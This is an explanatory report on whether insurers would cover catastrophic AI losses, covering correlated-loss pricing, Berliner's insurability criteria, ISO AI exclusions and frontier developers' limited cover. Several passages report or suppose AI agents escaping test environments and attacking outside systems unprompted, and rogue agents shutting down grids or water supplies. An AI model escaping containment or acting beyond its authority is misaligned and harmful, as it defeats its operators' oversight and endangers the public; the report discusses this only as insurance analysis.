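# Would insurers refuse to cover catastrophic AI risk, and would refusal deter developers?

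## How insurers price risk and why they refuse some risks

Under an insurance contract, a policyholder pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they happen. Businesses insure against fire, theft, injury, cyberattack and lawsuits, and many require suppliers to prove they have cover. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, spread through business after 2022. Insurers have since had to decide whether to pay when such a system gives ruinous advice, leaks data or helps somebody do harm. Many are now excluding AI losses from ordinary business policies. Frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable general AI models, can buy only a small part of the cover they might need.

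It is unclear whether insurers would refuse outright to cover an AI catastrophe, or whether refusal would make developers more careful. Kunreuther (1998) writes in *Paying the Price*, a book on natural-disaster insurance in the United States, that insurance has the potential to compensate people after a disaster and to reduce future losses. If insurers refuse cover, victims lose that source of compensation. The effect on future losses is harder to predict. A developer that must pay for its own accidents may take more care, but it may have little reason to if it could not pay for them anyway. Much of the writing on AI insurance comes from insurers, brokers and firms that sell AI cover, which all have an interest in how these questions are answered.

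### What a policy promises

Every policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and most have exclusions, which are clauses that remove a named kind of loss from coverage. A low limit can leave a firm almost as exposed as an exclusion would. A firm with a $1 million limit and a $1 billion court judgment against it would still owe $999 million.

Insurance on a firm's own property is easier to price than liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed. The worst that can happen to a warehouse is that it burns down with everything in it, and the insurer can find out beforehand what that would cost. The worst case for a liability policy depends on how many people the accident harms and what a court awards them, perhaps years later.

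Liability insurance also pays only where the law holds the policyholder responsible. According to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a claimant against an AI provider typically has to show actual harm, a breach of a duty of care or of a contract, and a causal link between the two. Many software providers limit their liability through their terms of service, and American courts are still working out what standard of care applies to software. An insurer pricing a developer's liability therefore has to guess how courts will rule as well as what harm the technology might cause.

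A policy may also cover a risk that it neither names nor excludes, and that nobody has therefore priced. Insurers call this silent cover, as opposed to affirmative cover, which names the risk and charges for it. The terms come from cyber insurance. After the destructive NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the London insurance market Lloyd's required property reinsurance contracts either to affirm cyber cover or to exclude it. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that silent AI cover is harder to identify than silent cyber cover was, because AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool somebody used, the product that failed or part of the background. If a fraudster uses AI to imitate a finance director on a video call and an employee wires the money, the firm might claim under its crime policy or its cyber policy, and either insurer might dispute the claim.

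Insurers collect no premium for silent cover and set no money aside for it. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, wrote in February 2026 that insurers selling general liability policies "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Customers seem to be counting on this cover anyway. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at firms using generative AI. More than 60% of those at medium and large firms believed their existing policies already covered generative AI risks, and some of them are probably right.

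### Pooling, capital and correlated losses

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each policyholder has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in the coming year. On average 100 of them will have a loss, so the expected cost is $100 million. The expected cost is the same whether the losses are independent or all happen together. If they all happen together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining one, an average of $100 million a year.

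The money the insurer must have ready depends on whether losses are correlated. If they are independent, the number of claims has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so claims in most years total between $90 million and $110 million. A common solvency standard, which European Union rules use, requires an insurer to survive all but the worst year in 200. Claims in that year would be about 2.58 standard deviations above the average, or roughly $126 million. If losses are fully correlated, so that one cause strikes every policyholder at once, the year in which everyone loses comes once in 100 years. That is more often than once in 200, so the insurer needs the whole $10 billion.

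Premiums can pay for the expected losses. Any losses above that have to come out of capital, which is money that investors leave at risk in the insurer and want a return on. If they want 8% a year, the independent pool needs $26 million of capital, which costs about $2 million a year, and the correlated pool needs $9.9 billion, which costs $792 million a year. The table leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit. Its middle column describes an insurer that does not know the true rate of loss, which matters for any new technology.

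| | Independent losses, known rate | Independent losses, uncertain rate | All losses strike together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Funds needed for the worst year in 200 | $126 million | $178 million | $10 billion |
| Capital above the expected loss | $26 million | $78 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | $2 million | $6 million | $792 million |
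| Total premium | $102 million | $106 million | $892 million |
| Premium per policy | $10,200 | $10,600 | $89,200 |

Pooling saves the policyholder nothing in the last case in the table. If it kept its own $1 million reserve at the same 8% cost of capital, it would also pay $89,200 a year ($10,000 in expected losses and $79,200 for the other $990,000). Insurance is normally cheap because policies don't all have to pay out in the same year, so a little capital can back many of them (in the independent pool, $2,600 per policy). Full correlation removes that advantage. The insurer would not need to refuse such a risk, because the buyer would turn down the price it quoted.

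The middle column assumes even odds that the true yearly chance of loss is 0.5% or 1.5%. This uncertainty acts like a mild correlation, because an insurer that has the rate wrong has it wrong for every policy, but it raises the premium by only about $4 million. Greater uncertainty would raise the premium more, and an insurer with no idea of the rate may reasonably refuse to offer cover. Still, missing data matters far less than correlation in this example, although people often give it as the main reason for refusing AI risks. Claims will also supply the missing data over time, but customers' losses will stay correlated as long as they all depend on the same model.

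Solvency rules do not always make an insurer hold enough to pay when all its policyholders lose at once. Suppose each policyholder in the example instead had a 0.9% risk of its own and a further 0.1% risk from a cause shared with all the others. Everyone would then lose together only once in 1,000 years, which falls outside the 1-in-200 standard, so holding about $115 million would satisfy the rule. The insurer would comply with the law until that year, when its policyholders would collect little more than 1% of what they were owed. So where an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, the pressure to refuse to cover it has to come from the insurer's own caution or from its reinsurers.

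Real insurers are better placed than the one in the example because they also insure houses, ships and lives. Large AI losses and large earthquake losses need not fall in the same year, so the same capital can back both. Reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy, spreads losses further. The market covers hurricanes this way, even though a hurricane also hits thousands of policyholders at once. Diversification and reinsurance help less with AI. Jia and colleagues warn that AI losses can spread very quickly between policyholders and hit many kinds of insurance at once. If a reinsurer backs fifty insurers whose customers all run one model, a single failure of that model could lead to claims from all fifty.

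An insurer can also cover a risk but lower the limit on what it pays. Cutting the limit in the example from $1 million to $20,000 reduces the insurer's loss in the worst year from $10 billion to $200 million, but leaves each policyholder to bear 98% of its own loss. Early cyber insurance, in the late 1990s, offered narrow cover with very low limits. Insurers' first response to a correlated risk is more likely to be low limits than outright refusal.

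### Berliner's nine criteria

Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, and the industry still uses them. Five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. Their three-step scale runs from minimal challenges to some challenges to a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models.

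| Criterion | What an insurer needs | How generative AI fares |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses come by chance, with some predictability | Hard to judge while nobody systematically validates the systems |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst case stays within the insurer's means | **Violation.** Faulty code, or failures in health care or finance, could cause systemic losses |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | **Violation.** Fines and misinformation can make single incidents very costly |
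| Loss frequency | Claims come often enough to estimate a rate | Little data so far, though enough losses should come in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The policyholder does not know far more than the insurer | **Violation.** Insurers struggle to verify the systems and how firms manage them |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers costs and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most |
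| Acceptable limits | Limits are high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits social values | Harmful or biased output may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | The cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The three violations are all actuarial. CSIS counts five of the remaining criteria at the middle grade and one at the mildest. (Its opening summary puts loss frequency among the three failures, but Jia and colleagues name average loss, and so does the body of the CSIS paper.)

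The case for the average-loss rating is weaker than it first looks because CSIS's evidence combines different kinds of loss. The losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false statement cost Air Canada, to the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS attributes them all to a system confidently generating false content, but they were a customer-service error, a fraud and a dispute over the use of copyrighted work. An insurer could price each separately, much as it prices car theft apart from car crashes.

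Information asymmetry looks like the more solid finding. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and reported that insurers are often unsure whether a customer uses AI at all. In the Geneva report, a contributor from the insurer Tokio Marine points out that models keep changing, which makes it hard to decide when to assess one. There are also signs of adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to want insurance most. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, firms that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for cover. The other problem is moral hazard, where insured customers take less care because the insurer will pay for the loss.

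Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective and open to interpretation. The difficulty is old. Berliner (1984) opened *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* by asking whether absolute, objective uncertainty exists, and thought the question had no definite general answer. Jia and colleagues also did not treat the three violations as a reason to stay out of the market. They urge insurers to start piloting AI products without waiting for perfect data. This advice suits the Geneva Association, whose members are insurers with a new product to sell.

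More importantly for catastrophes, the ratings describe the everyday risks of businesses that use generative AI, such as false output, copyright claims and data leaks. It is reasonable to expect losses from these risks to become frequent enough to price. Catastrophes would have to become frequent to be priced the same way, which nobody wants. More than two thirds of the firms surveyed said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for AI cover. That result was reported with caution, and it is little evidence that anyone would pay for tail-risk cover that correlation has made almost nine times as expensive.

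A white paper by the consultancy Privcore sorts generative AI harms into four categories by the number of claims, their size and how closely they correlate. It finds that insurers are highly likely to cover two of the categories, while cover for a third may be less affordable. Only the fourth, with many large and highly correlated claims, may fail Berliner's test of insurability.

### Three things called catastrophic AI risk

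People use "catastrophic AI risk" for at least three different events, and insurers stand in a different position towards each.

One is the failure of a single widely used model for thousands of customers at once. If a hiring tool starts rejecting qualified applicants, or a coding assistant inserts the same security hole everywhere, every business that relies on the model has a claim in the same month, even if each loss is ordinary. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Aon repeated the warning in November 2026, as Visavadia reported in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (2026). This is the correlated column of the table, and Leung and colleagues reach the same result by applying a shortened version of Berliner's list. Failures of a shared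 model are random enough to meet the list's test, and customers do not cause them. But the losses are not independent, the worst case has no clear ceiling, and a premium that covered it would exceed what any buyer would plausibly pay. None of the 26 insurance products and exclusions they surveyed covers the accumulated loss across many insurers.

Using several AI providers may reduce risk less than it seems to. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warning that losses can be correlated even when providers differ. Systems that look separate may share hidden weaknesses, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Zurich has a commercial reason to stress this risk, which justifies higher prices and tighter policy wording, but the warning may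 still be right.

The term also covers a disaster with mass casualties or the loss of vital infrastructure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on compulsory cover for frontier developers, gives as examples the failure of critical infrastructure and harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Losses like these may fall on one developer's liability policy, and they are hard to insure because so few developers exist to share them. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each had an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. An insurer covering all five would expect to pay $500 million a year, but the chance of at least one disaster is almost 5%, so it would again need $10 billion ready. At an 8% cost of capital, each developer would pay a premium of about $252 million a year for an expected loss of $100 million. That is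 much less than the $892 million a year a developer would pay if it kept its own $10 billion reserve, but it is still about two and a half times the expected loss. In the pool of 10,000 independent policies, the premium was only 2% above the expected loss.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that private insurers won't offer coverage much above $500 million, far below the $10 billion in that example. A large enough disaster would also bankrupt the developer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for an AI insurance market, discusses how victims would still be compensated in that case.

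Finally, some people use "catastrophic AI risk" to mean a loss of human control over AI so complete that no insurer or court would be left to pay. The Geneva report's appendix reproduces an older list of AI risks that includes "rogue AI", but the report's own seven categories of business risk do not. Leaving it out is sensible for insurance purposes, because insurance pays after the event and needs a claimant, a solvent insurer and a court to enforce the contract. An insurer could promise to cover such a catastrophe at no cost to itself, since nobody could collect. A premium therefore cannot reflect the danger, and neither granting nor refusing cover would change what a developer stands to pay for it. Insurance could affect the risk only indirectly, if precautions against smaller, insurable accidents also prevented a complete loss of control.

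The insurance question is therefore about shared model failures and about disasters after which insurers and courts still function. These disasters include some losses of control. For example, if an AI agent escaped its operators and shut down a regional power grid, victims could still sue the developer. Insurers would refuse to cover shared model failures mostly through exclusions and low limits in the policies of the many businesses that use the model. They would refuse to cover disasters mostly in the liability policies they sell to the developer.

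## Which AI losses insurers exclude and which they still cover

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where insurers have won wide permission to exclude AI losses from business policies. It is much less clear how often they do so. Insurers wrote most of today's policies without AI in mind, but CSIS reports general agreement that the broad wording covers AI. An ordinary AI loss is therefore probably still insured, up to the policy's limit.

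### How an exclusion reaches a policy

Most American insurers base their general liability policies on standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, and adjust them with attached amendments called endorsements. For an AI exclusion, ISO writes the wording, and each insurer files it with the regulator in every state where it wants to use it. The insurer then decides which customers' policies to attach it to, usually at renewal. ISO's AI forms are optional, as Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?*, so an insurer can file them and never use them.

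ISO published its AI wording in July 2025, and the forms took effect in January 2026. Verisk described the three versions to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI | Example of a claim it could defeat |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | An AI-designed bracket fails and injures a shopper |
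| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products sold and jobs completed | A deck collapses a year after a builder used AI to size the beams |

All three ISO forms amend commercial general liability insurance, which most firms buy in case they injure someone or damage property. That policy does not normally pay for purely financial harm. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a customer money, the firm would claim under its professional or technology liability policy, which the forms do not change. The forms matter more for a physical disaster, because claims for deaths and wrecked buildings go to general liability.

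ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, this definition is workable for an exclusion but treats a program that drafts an email the same as an agent that makes plans and acts on them. The definition also leaves some cases unclear. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole defective run, resulting in thousands of identical claims rather than one. The insurer could argue that each "pass" is a response, while the manufacturer could reply that the system generates nothing.

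An exclusion can apply even when the link between the AI and the harm is slight. A contractor who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job might find a later claim on that job excluded, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

Some insurers have written their own broader clauses. W.R. Berkley's exclusion bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product or service "incorporating" it. CSIS points out that the person suing need only allege that AI was involved. A firm that used no AI could therefore lose its cover because of an allegation in the complaint. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another exclusion that bars claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Berkley's filings also extend beyond general liability to the policies that protect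 directors and professionals, under which many financial claims would be made.

### Permission to exclude and exclusions in use

On April 23, 2026, the news site *The Information* reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damages. CSIS, which cites the report, puts the number of property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 at more than 60. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. (CGL is short for commercial general liability.)

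AIG's example shows why these filings are poor evidence of refusal. In its filing, AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and warned that claims would probably increase over time, but it has also said that it has no current plans to use the exclusion. Keeping the option costs the company little and could be useful if claims rise.

The newest count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors and so gains if they worry about gaps in their cover. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were already in force. The records came from 49 states and the District of Columbia. Rosanes reports that supporting filings peaked at 413 in February.

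A record in force means that an insurer may use a form in one state. The headline about "thousands of CGL policies" wrongly describes these records as policies. If 60 insurers each filed one form in all 50 of those jurisdictions, there would be 3,000 records, even if no customer had yet received the exclusion. A single record could also belong to an insurer that attaches the form to every policy it sells. The count shows that insurers across the country want the option, but not how many businesses have lost cover.

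Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Adoption shows up only as policies renew. Most commercial policies last a year, so by January 2027 nearly all will have come up for renewal at least once since the forms took effect.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to quickly add some kind of AI exclusion to most types of cover. But she also told Jergler that aggressive exclusions make a policy less attractive when every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Lam argues that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". Verisk sells the forms, but the argument is reasonable, since a bakery whose insurer excludes AI still has cover if a customer slips on the floor.

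Professional liability insurance, which covers bad advice and faulty services, may have changed faster. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 insurers in that market moved from silent cover, where policies don't mention AI, to either explicit AI cover or absolute exclusions.

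Insurers appear to be acting before they have paid many AI claims. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Other evidence suggests that claims are coming. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had AI-related losses. Wolfe Research, cited by CSIS, estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140% on the year before. Many lawsuits fail, and others concern losses that no policy covers, so these figures are compatible with few paid claims so far.

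By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had escaped controlled test environments and attacked outside companies' systems without instruction. The insurance market's response, reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), has mostly been an argument about policy wording. Analysts said it was hard to tell how traditional policy definitions apply to rogue agents, which sometimes use access that their owners gave them. Whether the access was authorized could decide a claim, since cyber policies commonly cover unauthorized access to a computer system.

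Doyle warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer said AI is often so mixed up with the other causes of a loss that nobody could separate them. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has reason to oppose exclusions, but Studer's point still seems right for everyday losses. If a delivery driver follows an AI-planned route and hits a cyclist, it is hard to say whether the accident "arose out of" AI.

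### Whether anyone excludes only systemic events

The exclusions described above apply whenever AI was involved, whether the loss is $5,000 or $5 billion. They therefore exclude everyday errors that affect a single customer as well as failures shared by thousands, even though the shared failures do far more to make AI expensive to insure.

Leung and colleagues catalogued six exclusions or groups of exclusions, ranging from the ISO forms to clauses for architects and engineers, none of which applies only to the failure of a shared model. They list "provider-event exclusions" among the changes that would confirm their analysis if they appeared in the following 12 to 24 months. Insurers' filings are not always public, so a clause that narrow may already exist, but it is not yet common.

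*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends such a clause, advising insurers to write affirmative cover for AI agents but exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, which usually belongs to another company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the market for supplying models to businesses, so a defect in one company's models could affect a large share of an insurer's customers. The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents.

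The clause would be hard to keep narrow. The report's examples of upstream failures are outages, systemic defects and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). But hallucination is the AI risk that insurers most widely advertise cover for, according to Leung and colleagues. A clause that excluded every hallucination from the underlying model could remove much of the cover the customer thought it was buying. An exclusion limited to catastrophes would have to depend on how many customers the failure affected, which no single customer can see.

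Hurricanes are easier to define in an insurance contract than AI failures because a weather service names each storm and measures its strength, so both sides can agree on whether it happened. There is no standard way to name or measure a model's decline at one kind of question after an update. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concedes that without technical logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own setup caused a loss. In those cases, the insurer and the customer would still not know whether the exclusion applied when a claim was filed.

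Insurers and customers would also have to agree on what counts as one loss. Many policies have a separate limit for each loss and a clause that treats related claims as one loss. If a faulty dataset leads an assistant to give 1,000 clients the same wrong answer, the insurer might owe one limit or many. After the attack on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether it was one event or two. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that AI policies should define in advance what makes errors related, such as a common dataset.

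### What existing policies still pay for

Three attempts to measure the remaining cover give very different impressions, mostly because they count different things.

The bleakest account of AI coverage is a grid in the Geneva Association report by Jia and colleagues, adapted from work by the broker Aon. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of business insurance, which gives 112 combinations. Cover is available in 13, limited in 9 and excluded in the other 90. CSIS presents the grid as showing that insurers are retreating from AI.

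The 90 exclusions exaggerate the gap in cover, because firms buy different policies for different losses. If each of the 14 risks had full cover under exactly one type of policy, 98 of the 112 cells would still read "excluded". The grid also describes a single date, so it can't show whether insurers are withdrawing cover. It does show real gaps, because some AI risks have no cover under any of the eight policies. General liability still covered injury and property damage from AI defects when the report appeared in October 2025, but CG 40 47 removes that cover wherever an insurer attaches it to a policy.

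Leung and colleagues are more hopeful. They compared 55 AI threats from security catalogs with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material. Fourteen of the 26 were products that name AI, six were older types of policy such as cyber and crime, and six were exclusions. Three people, using language models to help find sources, independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations and settled disagreements by discussion.

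| Code | Combinations | Share of those with a known position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent cover | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | – |

The 52.7% is an upper bound, as Leung and colleagues acknowledge, because a product page that advertises cover for a threat counted as affirmative cover even though the contract might be narrower. The figure also depends on which products were chosen. More than half are AI policies, and just four of those (from AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo) account for 137 of the 243 affirmative results. Each product has equal weight, so a start-up with a few hundred customers counts as much as the whole American cyber market. The study shows that somebody advertises cover for most AI threats, but it doesn't measure how much cover exists.

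The exclusions in the table depend on similar choices. Leung and colleagues coded one of Berkley's clauses as excluding 39 threats and the ISO forms as excluding only three, because they counted only threats that ISO's public wording directly captures. They warn that a literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more. They also treat exclusion as an insurer's choice, not proof that a risk is uninsurable, because other insurers cover many of the same threats. An insurer that excludes hallucination is therefore refusing a risk it could price, whereas it could not price a simultaneous failure at thousands of customers.

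The third measure concerns only AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to them was in silent cover. Rosanes notes that some in the industry think the report's warnings are overstated, and that AIUC has a commercial interest in the growth of specialist cover. It is believable that most of the exposure is silent, since AI policies are few and the exclusions are new, but the 90% figure deserves less trust. The same report says many insurers "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks", so it is hard to see how anyone could measure the silent part. It is also unclear whether the 90% refers to policy limits, expected losses or something else.

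Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises on getting the most from insurance, gives several examples of AI losses that silent cover may pay for. A company's cyber or property insurance may pay if an AI logistics platform fails and interrupts the company's supplies. Cyber, technology or general liability policies might cover claims over biometric data. Directors' insurance might cover claims by investors who sue a company for overstating what its AI can do. Leung and colleagues are more doubtful about the last example because insurance has long excluded deliberate misstatements.

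Some insurers may also be providing silent cover for AI risks they have not examined, and may exclude those risks once they do. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate Deloitte survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different people different questions.

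### Policies that name AI

A small group of firms sells policies that explicitly cover AI losses. Many are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while a larger insurer carries the risk. Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, launched its AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised its highest limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million, tied to an audit against its own standard. Testudo began writing policies in January 2026. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, has sold AI liability cover to small businesses since March 2026.

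The oldest product, Munich Re's aiSure, dates from 2018 and works differently. An AI company guarantees its customers that a model will perform to an agreed level, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Premiums rise with use, and each guarantee has its own limit. Regular reporting also lets Munich Re see whether several customers' models are getting worse at the same time. This helps control correlated losses, but the guarantee is narrow. Leung and colleagues found that aiSure covered 12 of their 55 threats, compared with 44 for AIUC's policy.

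Other insurers add AI wording to policies that firms already hold. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Coalition pays a firm's costs of responding to a deepfake (a synthetic video or recording of a real person), but any money wired to the fraudster still has to be claimed under the crime policy. These additions often carry a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss within the policy.

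*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that today's highest coverage limits are one or two orders of magnitude below what the largest business deployments will need, and calls the policies expensive and often narrow. The number of products covering a threat also doesn't closely track how often it occurs. Leung and colleagues mention a companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, that matched their 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered gradual decline in a model's accuracy, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

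Even these limits add up when losses are correlated. If 400 firms each hold a $25 million policy and one model's failure causes losses at all of them, the claims could reach $10 billion. An insurer that wants to sell many such policies will have to cap its total payout for one model's failure, exclude such failures, or find someone else to take on the risk.

### Whether AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did

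The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They say several kinds of liability insurance already cover AI losses without mentioning AI, and they expect growth in the "tiny bits" of cover now on sale that expressly include AI. Cyber insurance started the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They want courts deciding AI cases to expect a similar market for AI.

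About twenty years ago, insurers found that their ordinary policies implicitly covered hacking and data breaches. They excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies, and Lyons sees the same pattern repeating faster with AI. Exclusions may help the market for AI insurance grow. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re predicts that they will create "repurchase demand" from firms that want their lost cover back. Munich Re hopes to sell them that cover, but firms did buy cyber insurance for this reason.

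AI insurance may be harder to develop than cyber insurance was. Standalone cyber policies were already available when ISO dealt with cyber risk in its standard general liability forms. Rosanes reports that no admitted product (one from an insurer licensed in the customer's state) fills the gap for AI. Cyber insurance also took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and its insurers had time to learn from claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI insurers probably can't wait for claims data, because the models change too quickly. It suggests that businesses could buy affirmative cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if insurers share incident data and agree on standards.

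Abraham and Sharkey are probably right that everyday AI losses are insurable. Customers want the cover, several insurers already quote a price for it, and most of these losses affect one firm at a time. They add that AI liability should be analyzed in separate categories, such as bodily injury and defamation, because trouble insuring one need not spread to the others.

Their argument is much weaker for catastrophes that hit many policyholders at once, as the cyber precedent itself shows. As cyber insurance grew, insurers excluded or capped many of the worst cases, including failures of critical infrastructure and attacks by states. Businesses could insure against an ordinary ransomware attack, but their policies covered the largest events only partly or not at all. If AI insurance develops the same way, it could become a big market and still exclude the failure of a model that everyone uses.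 A single disaster might also cause several categories of loss. An AI agent that shut down a city's water supply could injure people, damage property and stop thousands of businesses on the same day.

Growth in the AI insurance market would not be enough to cover the largest losses. Rosanes reports that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes a scenario, explicitly not a forecast, in which an AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. If the $16.6 billion figure for cyber insurance means annual premiums, those losses would equal about six years of premiums, which insurers also need to pay everyday claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* projects that catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. Although it comes from a company with every reason to be optimistic about AI insurance, the report describes much larger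 catastrophes as nearly uninsurable without government involvement.

Leung and colleagues say they would consider correlated losses a smaller problem than insurers fear if a serious failure at a model provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. Until something like that happens, insurers have to guess how closely their customers' losses would move together, and cautious insurers will assume a high correlation.

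## What cover frontier developers have and who carries the rest

OpenAI's reported insurance would pay at most 3% of a $10 billion claim. But some developers now have enough money to pay such a claim themselves. Whether victims of an AI disaster got compensation would therefore depend less on the developer's insurance than on which company a court held liable and how much money that company had left.

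### OpenAI's cover and Anthropic's settlement

OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, with help from the broker Aon. The figure comes from unnamed people familiar with the policy, cited in the *Financial Times* report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025). Another person told the newspaper that the amount was significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face (Insurance Journal, 2025). Even $300 million is less than the roughly $500 million that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts private insurers will offer.

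Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the market lacked "enough capacity" for model providers, PYMNTS reported. Aon is a broker, so it has little reason to understate how much cover it could find for a client like OpenAI.

The report is weaker evidence about catastrophes. It mostly concerned copyright lawsuits that authors and publishers had already filed, and insurers rarely sell new cover for existing lawsuits. OpenAI might find it easier to insure against an accident that has not happened yet. It is also unclear whether the $300 million applies to each claim or to a whole year of claims, and what the policy excludes.

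Anthropic has already had to pay a claim larger than OpenAI's reported insurance limit. In July 2026 a federal judge approved its $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers whose books it had copied from pirate websites. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not pay the full amount. EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much Anthropic paid from its own funds.

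Insurers had ordinary reasons to resist this claim. An earlier ruling in the case found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them. The liability therefore came from the company's own decision, and liability policies often exclude violations that the policyholder knew about. Standard general liability insurance covers copyright infringement only in advertisements. The settlement shows that a developer can survive a loss five times OpenAI's reported limit, but it is poor evidence of how insurers would treat a claim from an accident.

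### What developers tell investors

Anthropic disclosed more in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the American securities regulator on October 26 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", has the capacity to cover (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It adds that insurers may also lack the expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026) and that its current policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

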